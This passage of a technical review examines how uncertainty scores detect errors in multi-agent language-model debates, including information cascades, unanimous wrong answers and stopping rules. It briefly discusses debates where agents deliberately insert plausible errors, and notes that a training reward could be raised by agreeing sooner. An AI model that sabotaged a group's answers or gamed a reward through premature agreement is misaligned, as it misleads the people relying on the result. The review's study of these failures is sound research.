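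Tang and colleagues also tested the scores on sabotaged debates, in which one or more agents deliberately introduced plausible errors. With one such agent, the correlations between the system-level score and accuracy were slightly stronger, ranging from −0.81 to −0.89. When they kept only the half of the debates with the lowest uncertainty, accuracy rose to as much as 100%. But as they added saboteurs, the average score did not rise in proportion to the drop in accuracy.

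| Saboteurs among five agents (GSM8K) | Accuracy | Average system-level score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 0.285 |
| 1 | 54.9% | 0.522 |
| 2 | 41.8% | 0.548 |
| 3 | 9.4% | 0.614 |

The score is better at detecting a problem than at measuring its severity. The first saboteur lowered accuracy by 13.5 points and raised the score by 0.237. The third lowered accuracy by 32.4 points but raised the score by only 0.066. One persistent dissenter is enough to switch D from 0 to 1, after which the score has little room to rise.

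### Training agents to be stable and agree

If uncertainty accompanies failure, reducing it might prevent failure. Tang and colleagues test this with Uncertainty-Driven Policy Optimization (UDPO), which fine-tunes the agents by reinforcement learning. Each agent's reward has four parts. Three are each 1 minus the uncertainty score at one level, and the fourth is 1 if the group's final answer is correct and 0 if not.

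The weights on these parts differ between agents. For an agent with an average uncertainty of 0.4 on every measure, the method multiplies the weights on stability and agreement by 1.6 and divides the weight on correctness by 1.6. The least stable agents therefore have the most incentive to give stable answers and agree, and the least incentive to answer correctly.

Accuracy rose and uncertainty fell on all three benchmarks.

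| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | System-level score before | System-level score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 92.3% | 0.285 | 0.058 |
| TruthfulQA | 71.8% | 88.7% | 0.235 | 0.068 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.4% | 91.5% | 0.225 | 0.052 |

Two other multi-agent reinforcement learning methods reached only 73.6% and 75.8% on GSM8K. Removing any one of UDPO's three uncertainty rewards lowered its accuracy on GSM8K by 4 to 8 points, and removing the system-level reward lowered it the most. Tang and colleagues did not remove all three at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from rewarding correct answers alone.

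The size of the gain is also uncertain. In one set of results for debates among Qwen agents on GSM8K, accuracy rises from 65.8% before training to 90.2% after, a gain of 24 points. The results for sabotaged debates include the drop from normal accuracy, and those figures imply that normal accuracy was 69.8% before training and 82.4% after, a gain of 13 points.

Three of the four rewards do not depend on the correct answer. With all four weights set to 1, five agents that are unanimous from start to finish earn 4 if they are right and 3 if they are wrong. Five agents that stay split 3–2 in favour of the right answer earn between 2.7 and 2.9, less than the unanimous group that was wrong. The reward for correctness can still train agents towards correct answers, as the accuracy figures suggest it did, but agents could also raise their reward by agreeing sooner.

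This kind of training may make the scores less useful as a warning. All the correlations above come from agents without UDPO training. Agents that have learned to agree will probably agree on some of their remaining errors, and a low score will then be weaker evidence that they are right.

### How UMAS scores every turn

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and a response to which the model gave a low probability may be less reliable even if every agent gives the same answer. *UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) builds a score for a whole debate from these probabilities, without comparing the agents' answers.

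1. **Confidence.** The confidence c of a response is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities. It is always negative, and a value closer to zero means more confidence.
2. **Credibility of peers.** When agent i revises its response after reading agent j's, UMAS compares their confidence in the previous round by computing (cⱼ − cᵢ)/cᵢ. Because cᵢ is negative, the result is negative if the peer was more confident and positive if it was less confident.
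3. **Trust weight.** A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns each result into a number between 0 and 1. The trust weight w is 1 minus the average of these numbers over all peers. It is 0.5 if everyone was equally confident and lower if the peers were less confident than agent i.
4. **Update.** The agent's new running confidence is (1 − w) × its previous running confidence + w × the confidence of its new response. In the first round, the running confidence is simply c, and in later rounds steps 2 and 3 use the running values.
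5. **Average.** The system's uncertainty is minus the average running confidence over all agents and rounds.

In one of the paper's examples, three agents correctly answer a biology question with confidences of −43, −13 and −13.05. Agent 3 then reads the other two responses and writes a longer one with the same answer and a confidence of −41.02. Agent 1 was much less confident than agent 3, and agent 2 was about as confident as agent 3, which gives a trust weight of 0.29. The running confidence is 0.71 × (−13.05) + 0.29 × (−41.02) = −21.16. Agent 3's second response had a lower total mainly because it contained more tokens, not because the agent had become less sure of its answer. The update dampens the effect of length.

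The second example shows a drawback. The question asks how many transactions an investor should make, given the interest on some bonds and the cost of each transaction. Agent 3 first uses a square-root formula and answers 20, with a confidence of −59.67. Both of its peers calculate 200, which is not among the options, so one picks 5 and the other picks 10 as more practical numbers. In round 2, agent 3 drops its method, repeats their calculation and picks 10, which happens to be correct, with a confidence of −182.83.

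The peers were far less confident, so the trust weight is only 0.11. Agent 3's running confidence is −73.69, with nearly nine-tenths of the weight on the confidence of its old response, which supported a different answer. Agent 3 appears to have copied an answer and found a reason for it afterwards, and UMAS assigns the copied answer confidence that came from the agent's original answer.

### What UMAS detects

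Li, Duan and colleagues tested UMAS on two systems. The first was a simultaneous debate with three agents and three rounds. At the end, a model is given the three agents' last answers and prompted for the group's answer. The second was DyLAN, a system of four agents that drops the less useful ones as it runs. They used 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, medicine, programming and two kinds of mathematics. The table shows AUROC averaged over both systems and all five benchmarks.

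| Score | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of the final response | 48.90% | 49.83% | 47.75% |
| Semantic entropy, using only the extracted answer | 55.50% | 54.22% | 56.01% |
| Best existing score of the final response | 63.00% | 64.86% | 68.89% |
| Confidence averaged over all turns, without trust weights | 70.32% | 71.49% | 73.12% |
| UMAS | 74.93% | 74.02% | 75.75% |

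Semantic entropy of the full final response was no better than guessing, although Farquhar and colleagues reported an average of 79% for single models. Li, Duan and colleagues think the long responses confuse the smaller model that checks whether two responses mean the same thing. But semantic entropy still scored close to chance when they compared only the extracted answers.

The sampling method may explain this. All five final responses came from the same finished debate, so the model had read the same three solutions each time. If those solutions agree, the model will probably repeat their answer every time, right or wrong. The resulting entropy measures how consistently the model sums up one finished debate, which is different from both within-run and between-run entropy.

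Most of the improvement over existing scores came from including the earlier turns. Across the 20 combinations of system, benchmark and model for Llama and GPT-4o mini, averaging confidence over the whole debate raised AUROC from 62.09% to 70.91%. Averaging also improved every other score tested, including semantic entropy of the extracted answers, whose AUROC rose from 54.86% to 59.12%. Adding the trust weights raised the AUROC of averaged confidence by another 3.6 points, to 74.47%.

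Li, Duan and colleagues also tried scoring only the last round, which gave 72.74%. They conclude that early turns are informative because a debate that needed correcting is riskier than one that was right from the start. But the last-round score also includes the earlier turns, because the running confidence carries them forward. If every trust weight is 0.5, the first-round responses make up 25% of each agent's last running confidence. With the same weights, they make up 58% of the UMAS score, which averages over all three rounds, and the last-round responses make up 17%.

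UMAS therefore largely measures how confident the agents were before they read one another's answers. That is sensible to measure and may explain why the score performs better than scores of the final response. But it requires a round in which the agents answer independently, which a sequential debate lacks.

Length also accounts for part of the signal. Total log-probability falls with every additional token, and agents tend to write more when a question is difficult. The number of tokens alone had an AUROC of 66.28%, higher than any existing score averaged over the same 20 combinations. When Li, Duan and colleagues compared only debates of similar length, UMAS's AUROC fell from 74.47% to 69.26%, but it was still 8.2 points ahead of the best existing score, so UMAS measures more than length.

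UMAS's performance also varied by subject. It scored between 74% and 84% on general knowledge with Llama and GPT-4o mini, but only between 57% and 65% on programming problems, so it is a weak warning sign there.

UMAS takes little extra computation because it needs no additional responses, but it requires token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. When a debate is repeated, UMAS can also help choose an answer. Li, Duan and colleagues ran each GPT-4o mini debate five times and kept the run with the lowest uncertainty. Accuracy rose from 83.7% to 96.3% on algebra problems and from 70% to 76% on general knowledge. They compared this method with a single run and with choosing by other scores, but not with a majority vote over the five runs, which would have required no more runs.

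The paper acknowledges that UMAS cannot detect an error that all the agents share and are confident about. It attributes this to the absence of a dissenting peer, but UMAS compares only confidence, so it would not register disagreement anyway. The more basic reason is that confident wrong responses have high token probabilities, as confident right ones do. If the agents agree on a wrong answer but generate it with low confidence, they may still receive a high uncertainty score. UMAS may therefore catch some unanimous errors, which a score based on the final vote cannot do.

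### Comparing models and comparing runs

Other methods collect more answers than a single debate provides. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, propose collaborative entropy, which needs no debate at all. Several different models each answer a question several times, and the method groups answers with the same meaning. It then adds two quantities:

- the average semantic entropy within each model, which is high if individual models are unsure
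- the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each model's answers from the answers of all the models together, which is high if the models disagree

Suppose two models always answer B and a third always answers D. Each model is completely consistent, so the first quantity is 0. The combined answers are two-thirds B and one-third D, so the divergence is ln(3/2) = 0.41 for each of the first two models and ln 3 = 1.10 for the third, an average of 0.64. A score based only on each model's consistency would show no uncertainty here. Collaborative entropy is 0 only if all the models always give the same answer.

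With equal weights on the models, the total equals the ordinary entropy of all the answers pooled together. Collaborative entropy adds a split of that total into uncertainty within models and disagreement between them. On 200 trivia questions, its AUROC was 68.3% with two models and 77.2% with three, compared with 67.0% and 68.7% for average semantic entropy. The practical benefit was less clear. With three models, discarding the most uncertain fifth of the questions left an accuracy of 39.4% under either score. Sun and colleagues leave systems that interact over several rounds to future work.

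*Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) applies the same split to debate. It samples several responses from each agent with the same debate history in its prompt, and computes the entropy of the pooled answers. Part of this entropy comes from disagreement between agents and the rest from variation within each agent. A single 3–2 vote cannot separate the two, because each agent gives only one answer. The same vote could occur if three agents would choose B every time and two would choose D every time, or if all five would vary between the options when resampled.

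*Every Response Counts* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty by comparing whole runs. The method runs the same system ten times on the same question and converts every step of every run into a vector that represents its meaning. The vectors form a three-dimensional array, or tensor, indexed by run, step and vector component. Tensor decomposition then approximates the array with a few patterns common to all the runs. The uncertainty score is the error in this approximation, which is large if the runs took different courses.

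In one example, all ten runs found the correct distance between two points, √10, but some were brief, some were long-winded and some corrected a mistake. The tensor method gave a low uncertainty of 0.05, while a method that adds up uncertainty step by step gave 0.88, because longer runs have more steps to add.

The tensor method's AUROC ranged from 55.0% to 75.4% across 27 combinations of system, benchmark and model. It beat the other methods in every combination, but was sometimes not much better than guessing. In one of the three systems, two agents play a user and an assistant; in another, a central agent assigns tasks to the rest; and in the third, the software chooses who speaks next. None of these is a debate of the usual kind. The method also needs ten full runs per question, which is the main obstacle to routine use.

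| Method | What it compares | Extra responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| System-level score of Tang and colleagues | The agents' final answers in one debate | None |
| UMAS | Token probabilities of all responses in one debate | None |
| Collaborative entropy | Answers from several models that have not debated | Several answers per model |
| *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* | Answers resampled from each agent during a debate | Several responses per agent |
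| Tensor method | Every step of repeated runs | Nine more runs |

Only the tensor method repeats the whole interaction, so it can detect differences between runs that each end in agreement. The other methods can detect only uncertainty that appears within a single debate or among models that have not debated.

Wrong answers receive higher uncertainty scores than right ones on average, and this has been found with several kinds of score, system and question. But the ranking is far from reliable for individual answers. UMAS has an AUROC of 74%, which means that when a right answer and a wrong one are picked at random, the right one gets the higher uncertainty about a quarter of the time.

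## The case that a cascade hides from output uncertainty

Most uncertainty scores measure disagreement, and a cascade produces agreement. In the 1992 model, such scores would miss a cascade for the following reasons.

1. From cascade onset, every agent gives the same answer, whatever its private signal.
2. Identical answers have an entropy of zero.
3. Answers that don't depend on private signals give an observer no new evidence, so public belief stays where it was at onset.

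A cascade therefore lowers the entropy of the answers without making the group's answer any more likely to be right.

### Zero entropy with 0.81 bits of doubt

Suppose p = 0.7 and the first ten agents all answer B. Within-run entropy is 0. Public belief in B has been 75.3% since the second answer, and the entropy of that belief is

H = −(0.753 log₂ 0.753 + 0.247 log₂ 0.247) = 0.308 + 0.498 = 0.81 bits.

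Uncertainty about the correct answer was 1 bit before anyone answered, so ten unanimous answers have removed less than a fifth of it. If indifferent agents follow their own signals instead of tossing a coin, public belief in the unanimous answer rises to 84.5%, which still leaves 0.62 bits of uncertainty.

An early dissenter makes the entropy positive, but only for a while. Suppose the answers are B, D, B, B, followed by a B from every later agent. The first two answers cancel out and the next two start a cascade.

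| Answers so far | Entropy of the answers | Entropy of public belief |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (one D) | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 12 (one D) | 0.41 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 100 (one D) | 0.08 bits | 0.81 bits |

The two figures in the first row match by coincidence. After that, the entropy of the answers keeps falling although nobody has learned anything.

The model also predicts how well entropy separates right answers from wrong ones. The table compares three agents who answer independently with three who answer in sequence, again with p = 0.7.

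| | Independent | In sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 34.3% | 59.5% |
| Split, majority right | 44.1% | 14.7% |
| Split, majority wrong | 18.9% | 6.3% |
| Unanimous and wrong | 2.7% | 19.5% |
| AUROC of entropy | 65.6% | 52.3% |

With three agents in sequence, entropy is barely better than guessing, and once a cascade has started it is no better. The only disagreement in the outputs then comes from pairs of agents that disagreed before the cascade. A pair disagrees with probability p(1 − p) whichever option is right, so wrong cascades are exactly as likely as right ones to follow early disagreement, and entropy's AUROC is 50%.

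That result assumes that all questions are equally hard. Harder questions produce more early disagreement and more wrong cascades, so entropy helps slightly when difficulty varies. If signals are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 60% on the other half, checking for earlier disagreement detects wrong cascades with an AUROC of only 53%.

An observer who knew p could give every cascade a 75.3% chance of being right. The estimate would be accurate on average, but it would be the same for every cascade, so the observer could not use it to identify the wrong ones.

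### Two debates scored with the same formula

The system-level score of Tang and colleagues illustrates the problem. In two invented debates, five agents choose between two options in an opening round and five further rounds, giving 30 answers per debate.

In the first debate, the agents answer independently and split 3–2 for B. They then all answer B for five rounds. B gets 28 of the 30 answers, so the entropy over all rounds is 0.35. Nobody disagrees at the end, and removing one agent would not change the result, so the score is (0.35 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.12.

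In the second debate, the agents speak in turn. The first speaker answers B, and the others copy that answer in every round. All three parts of the score are 0.

| | Independent start, then agreement | Everyone copies the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 5 | 1 |
| Share of agents that revised their answer | 0.4 | 0 |
| Inter-agent uncertainty | 0.1 | 0 |
| System-level score, entropy over all rounds | 0.12 | 0 |
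| System-level score, entropy over the final round | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that B is right, with p = 0.7 | 70% | 70% |

In Tang and colleagues' GSM8K debates, the score averaged 0.09 for successes and 0.67 for failures. Both invented debates look like successes by this measure, and the copied one scores lower than the average success.

The last row assumes that the later rounds add no new information. Three signals for B and two for D then amount to one net signal for B, which is as much evidence as the first speaker's answer provides on its own. A good score would be the same for both debates and show that both are fairly uncertain.

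Tang and colleagues began every debate with an independent round, so the second debate could not have occurred in their experiment. We therefore can't infer much from their averages about how the score would perform in a sequential debate.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Unanimous errors are common even when agents do start independently. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three different models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) debated MMLU-Pro questions from eight subjects. The models first answered alone, then revised their answers three times after reading summaries of one another's responses. The debates on the 4,158 test questions ended as follows.

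| Final round | Questions |
|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 3,434 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 586 |
| Not unanimous | 138 |

Even if every divided group was wrong, 586 of 724 errors, or 81%, would have been unanimous. Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures for each subject suggest that the true share was about 90%. An uncertainty score based on the final votes would have given all 586 unanimous errors its lowest value.

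The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 of the questions, and on 469 of those (23.9%) they all ended up giving the same wrong answer. The rate was 12.1% in mathematics and 34.8% in law. Wang and colleagues attribute this to social reinforcement. They also had each model revise its answers alone, but they report only the accuracy of those answers, not how often the models agreed on a wrong one. Debate also raised the accuracy of the majority vote (from 67.6% to 80.0% in engineering), so the agents were not simply copying one another's mistakes.

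In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured agreement between agents with and without communication. Ten copies of one small model answered each question and then revised their answers twice. In debate, each agent read the reasoning of the other nine, while in self-correction it saw only its own previous answer. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school arithmetic problems with larger, less common ones, and from five difficult subjects in the exam benchmark MMLU. Consensus in the table is the average share of agents that gave the most common answer.

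| Model and benchmark | Consensus, debate | Consensus, self-correction | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 83.5% | 73.0% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 67.6% | 46.5% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 42.3% | 55.2% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 90.1% | 81.7% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 79.6% | 64.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
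| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU | 83.5% | 84.1% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

For Qwen and Llama, debate increased consensus by 8 to 21 points without improving accuracy. An uncertainty score based on agreement would have rated the debates as more reliable than self-correction, although they were at best equally reliable. The accuracy differences for Llama are small enough to be due to chance.

Agents also abandoned correct answers from one round of debate to the next. Qwen's agents abandoned 6.9% of theirs on GSM-Hard and 12.9% on MMLU, while Llama's abandoned 10.9% and 21.4%. Some agents would have changed their answers without reading anyone else's, as Hao and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

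On MMLU, Qwen's agents corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and lost 12.9% of their right ones. The higher correction rate doesn't necessarily mean a net gain, because the two percentages apply to groups of different sizes. If 60 answers in 100 are right before the debate, the agents lose 7.7 right answers and gain 7.6, so the changes nearly cancel out.

Reading two peers had almost as much effect as reading nine. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents adopted the previous round's most common answer 69.4% of the time with two peers and 73.4% with nine. This fits the 1992 model, in which two matching answers are enough to start a cascade, but persuasion could produce the same pattern.

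### What agents lose by keeping only what they agree on

Agreement can also remove information that no later score can recover. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for two debaters and a judge who decides a yes-or-no question. M is everything the debaters say, and Φ(M) is the part on which they agree. Φ(M) can be worked out from M, so it contains no information about the answer that M lacks. A judge who makes the best use of the evidence therefore makes at least as many errors with Φ(M) as with M.

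The judge makes more errors if the discarded disagreement would sometimes have reversed the verdict. Suppose B and D start out equally likely, and both debaters accept a fact that favours B by 1.5 to 1. One debater also has evidence that favours B by 2 to 1, and the other has evidence that favours D by 4 to 1. A judge who hears everything puts the odds on B at 1.5 × 2/4 = 0.75 to 1 and chooses D. A judge who hears only the agreed fact chooses B with 60% confidence.

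If the second debater's evidence had favoured D by only 2 to 1, the two pieces of evidence would have cancelled out. The judge would have chosen B either way, and dropping the disagreement would have done no harm.

The same reasoning applies to uncertainty scores. The final votes are part of the transcript, so a score based on them can use no more information than the transcript contains. In a cascade, agents with contrary signals never mention them, so the transcript omits those signals.

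Chen and colleagues tested consensus-seeking debate on finding mistakes in GPT-4's responses. They measured performance by F2, a score out of 100 that gives more weight to finding mistakes than to avoiding false alarms. GPT-4o mini scored 82.2 alone. It reached 85.0 when it debated with Llama 3.1 70B, which is about equally good at the task, but only 75.0 with the much weaker Mistral Small. When two debaters initially disagreed, which view prevailed depended little on which debater was right.

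The paper also proposes a collaborative protocol that asks each debater to supply evidence the other has missed. Over ten repetitions with four pairings of models, it scored 0.6 to 2.6 points higher than consensus-seeking debate. Preserving disagreement may account for only part of this modest gain, because the protocol also makes debaters check quotations and look for flaws in their own claims.

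### Stopping a debate when entropy is low

The weakness of entropy matters more if software uses it to decide when to stop. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, propose a rule that ends a debate once the entropy of the agents' answers falls below

θ = log₂(number of options) × (1 − e^(−0.14n)),

where n is the number of agents. The group then gives its most common answer. They chose the constant 0.14 because it gave the highest average accuracy on a separate set of 100 questions. The threshold rises with the number of agents and options, so larger debates can stop with more disagreement. The table shows each threshold and the most divided vote that would end the debate.

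| Agents | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.34 bits (3–0) | 0.69 bits (3–0) | 1.14 bits (2–1) |
| 5 | 0.50 bits (5–0) | 1.01 bits (3–2) | 1.67 bits (2–2–1) |
| 7 | 0.62 bits (6–1) | 1.25 bits (5–1–1) | 2.08 bits (2–2–2–1) |

With five agents and ten options, the rule can stop a debate at 2–2–1, when no single answer is ahead.

A bigger problem is that Bilgin and colleagues use sequential debate. If the later agents all copy the first speaker, the entropy is 0 at the end of the first round. The stopping rule then ends the debate before any agent can reconsider, although only one answer was independent.

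In the 1992 model, with three agents, two options and p = 0.7, agents who answer in sequence are unanimous after the first round 79% of the time, and 24.7% of those unanimous answers are wrong. Agents who answer independently are unanimous only 37% of the time, and 7.3% of those unanimous answers are wrong. The same stopping rule is therefore much safer after an independent round.

Bilgin and colleagues also test a judge, a language model that scores the quality of each agent's argument. If all agents agree after the first round, the debate ends without using the judge, so the judge would never score the arguments in a unanimous early cascade.

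In tests, the entropy rule saved computation without an obvious loss of accuracy. With it, seven copies of the small model Phi-4-mini got 45.0% of MMLU-Pro questions right and generated a third fewer tokens than when the debate stopped at the first majority. Stopping at the first majority gave 43.2% accuracy, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Stopping early loses little accuracy if later rounds rarely correct anything, but it is risky to treat convergence as a sign that the answer is right.

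Waiting for unanimity doesn't remove that danger. In Wang and colleagues' debates, groups that became unanimous before the final round were right 94.9% of the time in mathematics but only 67.9% in law.

### Failures that stay visible

Many failing debates do end in disagreement. In the GSM-Hard debates of Bertalanič and Fortuna, Ministral's consensus fell to 42.3%, compared with 55.2% under self-correction, and its accuracy was less than half that of self-correction. Its agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers from one round to the next, and their answers scattered, so entropy would have given a useful warning.

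Wang and Yang (2026) found in *The Consistency Illusion* that debate can eliminate a majority. Three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answered medical questions independently, then revised once after reading each other's responses. The share of questions on which no two agents agreed rose from 0.4% to 15.2% on the exam benchmark MedQA, and from 5.6% to 14.2% on MedThink-Bench. With Llama 3.3 70B, it was only 2% after debate, so the effect depends on the model.

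It is less clear whether these lost majorities are a good warning. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points on MedQA and did not change on MedThink-Bench. Most of the lost majorities may already have been wrong, which would make the new disagreement informative. But a rule for settling three-way ties could also have kept accuracy from falling.

Wang and Yang's main finding is that, on MedThink-Bench, the arguments of agents that still agreed contradicted each other less often after debate but also became less similar. The researchers call this the consistency illusion. In their illustration, three agents correctly recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but give three incompatible accounts of how the drug works. The drop in similarity was negligible on MedQA. The drop in contradictions could be an artefact, because the measure leaves out questions on which no two agents agreed.

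In a version of the debate designed to make the agents' arguments more consistent, each agent had to back every claim with a named medical fact and state whether it accepted the others' claims. The share of MedQA questions without a majority fell to 0.4%, and the arguments became much more similar. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower than in ordinary debate, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents can therefore agree far more, even in their reasoning, without being right more often.

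Disagreement in the opening round can also help detect errors that are unanimous by the end. In Wang and colleagues' debates, 80% of the 586 unanimous errors began with disagreement, compared with 39% to 44% of the unanimous correct answers. Opening disagreement alone would therefore separate the two groups with an AUROC of 68% to 70%, even though the final votes are unanimous in both. Sequential debates lack this signal because they have no independent opening round.

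Agents can also reveal doubt by stating probabilities, and in the 1992 model honest probabilities prevent cascades. Wang and colleagues asked their agents for a probability for every option and averaged the results. They then applied conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to find a cut-off that the right option clears about 95% of the time. For a new question, it keeps every option above the cut-off as a plausible answer. The system gives an answer if only one option remains and refers the question to a person if several do.

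This method referred 81.9% of the unanimous errors to a person, along with 31.9% of the unanimous right answers. Setting a threshold on the entropy of the averaged probabilities worked almost as well, referring 80.0% of the errors and 35.1% of the right answers. Entropy can thus catch most unanimous errors if it is computed from stated probabilities instead of votes.

The conformal method's results varied widely by subject. In chemistry, it referred 82.5% of unanimous errors and 18.8% of unanimous right answers. In law, it referred nearly everything, including 97.5% of the errors and 95.9% of the right answers. In mathematics, it referred only 11.4% of the 35 unanimous errors, because the agents were confident even when they were wrong. UMAS, which uses token probabilities, also has trouble detecting errors that agents share confidently.

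Debate can also distort the stated probabilities. In engineering, the cut-off fell from 2.5% after the independent round to 0.5% after the last. To include the right answer 95% of the time, the method had to keep options that the agents by then considered almost impossible. Bertalanič and Fortuna likewise found that debate made agents' stated confidence worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

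### How many errors are unanimous

How far a cascade can hide from a vote-based score depends on the share of errors that are unanimous. Call this share u. A unanimous wrong answer gets the lowest possible score, so at best it ties with a right answer, and a tie counts as half. Even if the score ranks every other error perfectly, its AUROC cannot exceed

(1 − u) + u/2 = 1 − u/2.

| Debates | Share of errors that are unanimous | Upper limit on AUROC |
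|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, GSM8K | at most 37% | 82% or higher |
| Wang and colleagues, MMLU-Pro | at least 81% | 60% or lower |
| Wang and colleagues, LogiQA (logical reasoning) | at least 87% | 57% or lower |
| Wang and colleagues, GPQA (graduate-level science) | at least 76% | 62% or lower |
| 1992 model, three independent agents | 12.5% | 94% |
| 1992 model, three agents in sequence | 76% | 62% |

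The 37% comes from the failures' average score of 0.67, using the definition in which entropy covers all rounds. Under that definition, a debate that ends in unanimity can score up to 1/3. If entropy covers only the final round, at most 23% of the failures ended in unanimity.

Final votes can therefore be a good warning in debates like Tang and colleagues' but a poor one in debates like Wang and colleagues'. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Five agents are less likely than three to agree completely. A wrong answer to an arithmetic problem can be any number, whereas a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options for agents to converge on. Wang and colleagues' three models also agreed on 97% of all questions by the end, which left few divided votes.

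All the measured debates in the table began with independent answers. Sequential debates may produce a larger share of unanimous errors, because an agent can drop a correct answer before stating it.

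## What can be measured when a cascade begins

Cascade onset is the first turn where an agent's answer no longer depends on its private signal. Identifying it therefore requires knowing what the agent would have answered with a different signal. A single transcript can't establish onset because it contains only the answer the agent gave with the signal it had.

The 1992 model is an exception, because the theory specifies what each agent would have done. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) treats the answers as a random walk, in which each B is a step up and each D is a step down. If indifferent agents follow their own signals, a cascade starts when one option leads by two. With p = 0.7, this takes 3.4 answers on average, and anyone who knows the rule can find the onset by counting the answers. Nobody knows how a language model weighs its own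 working against other agents' answers, so researchers have to measure how much its answer depends on its signal.

A natural measure is

Δ = P(agent answers B, given a signal for B) − P(agent answers B, given a signal for D),

with the same earlier answers in both cases. In the worked example with coin tosses, Δ is 1 for agent 1, 0.5 for agent 2 after one B, and 0 for agent 3 after two B's. For a language model, researchers can only estimate Δ by collecting many answers under each signal. With 200 answers per signal, the standard error can be as large as 5 percentage points, so an estimate of zero doesn't rule out a weak dependence.

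Variation in an agent's answers does not prove that it still uses its private signal. *Learning to Unlearn* (2025) points out that random deviations from a cascade carry no information unless they depend on private signals. An agent that randomly answers D one time in ten, whatever its signal, is still in the cascade.

Under the simpler criterion that Bajaj and colleagues propose, a cascade is present when earlier agents' positions predict the final decision better than the evidence does. But shared errors can satisfy this criterion without any copying. If two instances of a model misread a credit application in the same way, each one's verdict predicts the other's better than the evidence does.

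### When a correct majority turns wrong

Li and colleagues tracked when debates went wrong, which is easier to observe than when agents stopped using their signals. Three copies of one model answered independently, then revised their answers simultaneously in each of three rounds. In the 253 collapses among 6,925 debates, a correct majority first became a wrong one in round one in 149 cases (59%), in round two in 47 and in round three in 57.

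The paper calls this round the onset, but a majority turning wrong is different from a cascade beginning. Two agents can weigh a bad argument against their own reasoning and find it convincing, which turns the majority wrong without a cascade. A cascade can also begin without any majority turning wrong. In the 1992 model, about three-quarters of cascades settle on the right answer when p = 0.7.

An appendix to the paper contains a toy calculation called a "cascade sanity check", in which each of three agents independently abandons the right answer with probability a. At least two must do so to produce a wrong majority, which happens with probability at most 3a² − 2a³, or 10.4% for a = 0.2. In a cascade, however, errors are not independent, because one agent's answer causes the next. The formula also applies only if all three agents start out right. If only two do and the third keeps its wrong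 answer, a wrong majority forms as soon as one of the two switches to that answer. The chance that at least one of them abandons the right answer is 36% for a = 0.2. Li and colleagues don't base any conclusions on the calculation, and they note that real agents' revisions are correlated.

What happens in the first round helps predict whether a debate will collapse. Using only information from before the debate, a statistical model ranked a debate that collapsed as riskier than one that didn't 66.9% of the time (its AUROC). Adding round 1 data on whether the majority had changed, how many agents had changed their answers and how much they agreed raised this to 76.8%. Using data from all three rounds, which are available only after the debate ends, raised it to 84.6%.

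Someone relying on a debate could not reproduce even the first of these figures, because the pre-debate information includes whether the opening majority was right, which they would not know. Only debates that start with a correct majority can collapse, so knowing whether the majority was right is enough to rule out many of the debates that do not collapse.

Disagreement among the agents' opening answers is a simpler warning sign. In nine smaller sets of debates, all starting with a correct majority, it separated the debates that collapsed from those that didn't with an AUROC of 87.8%. That makes sense, since one agent changing its answer can overturn a 2–1 majority but not a 3–0 one.

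### Why freezing the opening vote costs more than it saves

If collapses start early, one possible remedy is to skip the discussion and keep the opening vote. Li and colleagues calculated what this would have done in 6,525 debates among four locally run models.

| Model | Collapses prevented | Corrections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 98 |
| Phi-4-mini | 112 | 174 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50 | 461 |
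| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 71 |
| Total | 251 | 804 |

Freezing every debate would have lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. It would be worthwhile only if a collapse were at least 3.2 times as bad as a missed correction. More than half of the missed corrections came from Qwen3-4B, while for Llama the numbers of prevented collapses and missed corrections were nearly equal.

A more selective policy did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to freeze only the debates most at risk, tuned it on three of the models and tested it on the fourth. The classifier froze no debates, because no setting that froze any had improved accuracy on the first three models.

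Another rule kept the opening vote only when the majority changed in round 1. In a separate set of 1,255 debates in which collapses were more common, this prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. Keeping the opening vote in every debate in that set would have raised accuracy by 2.6 points, so the gain is not evidence that the rule chose the right debates.

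A change of majority is harmful if the opening majority was right and helpful if it was wrong. Telling these cases apart is difficult because it requires some idea of the correct answer, which the debate was supposed to provide.

### Agents that herd by design

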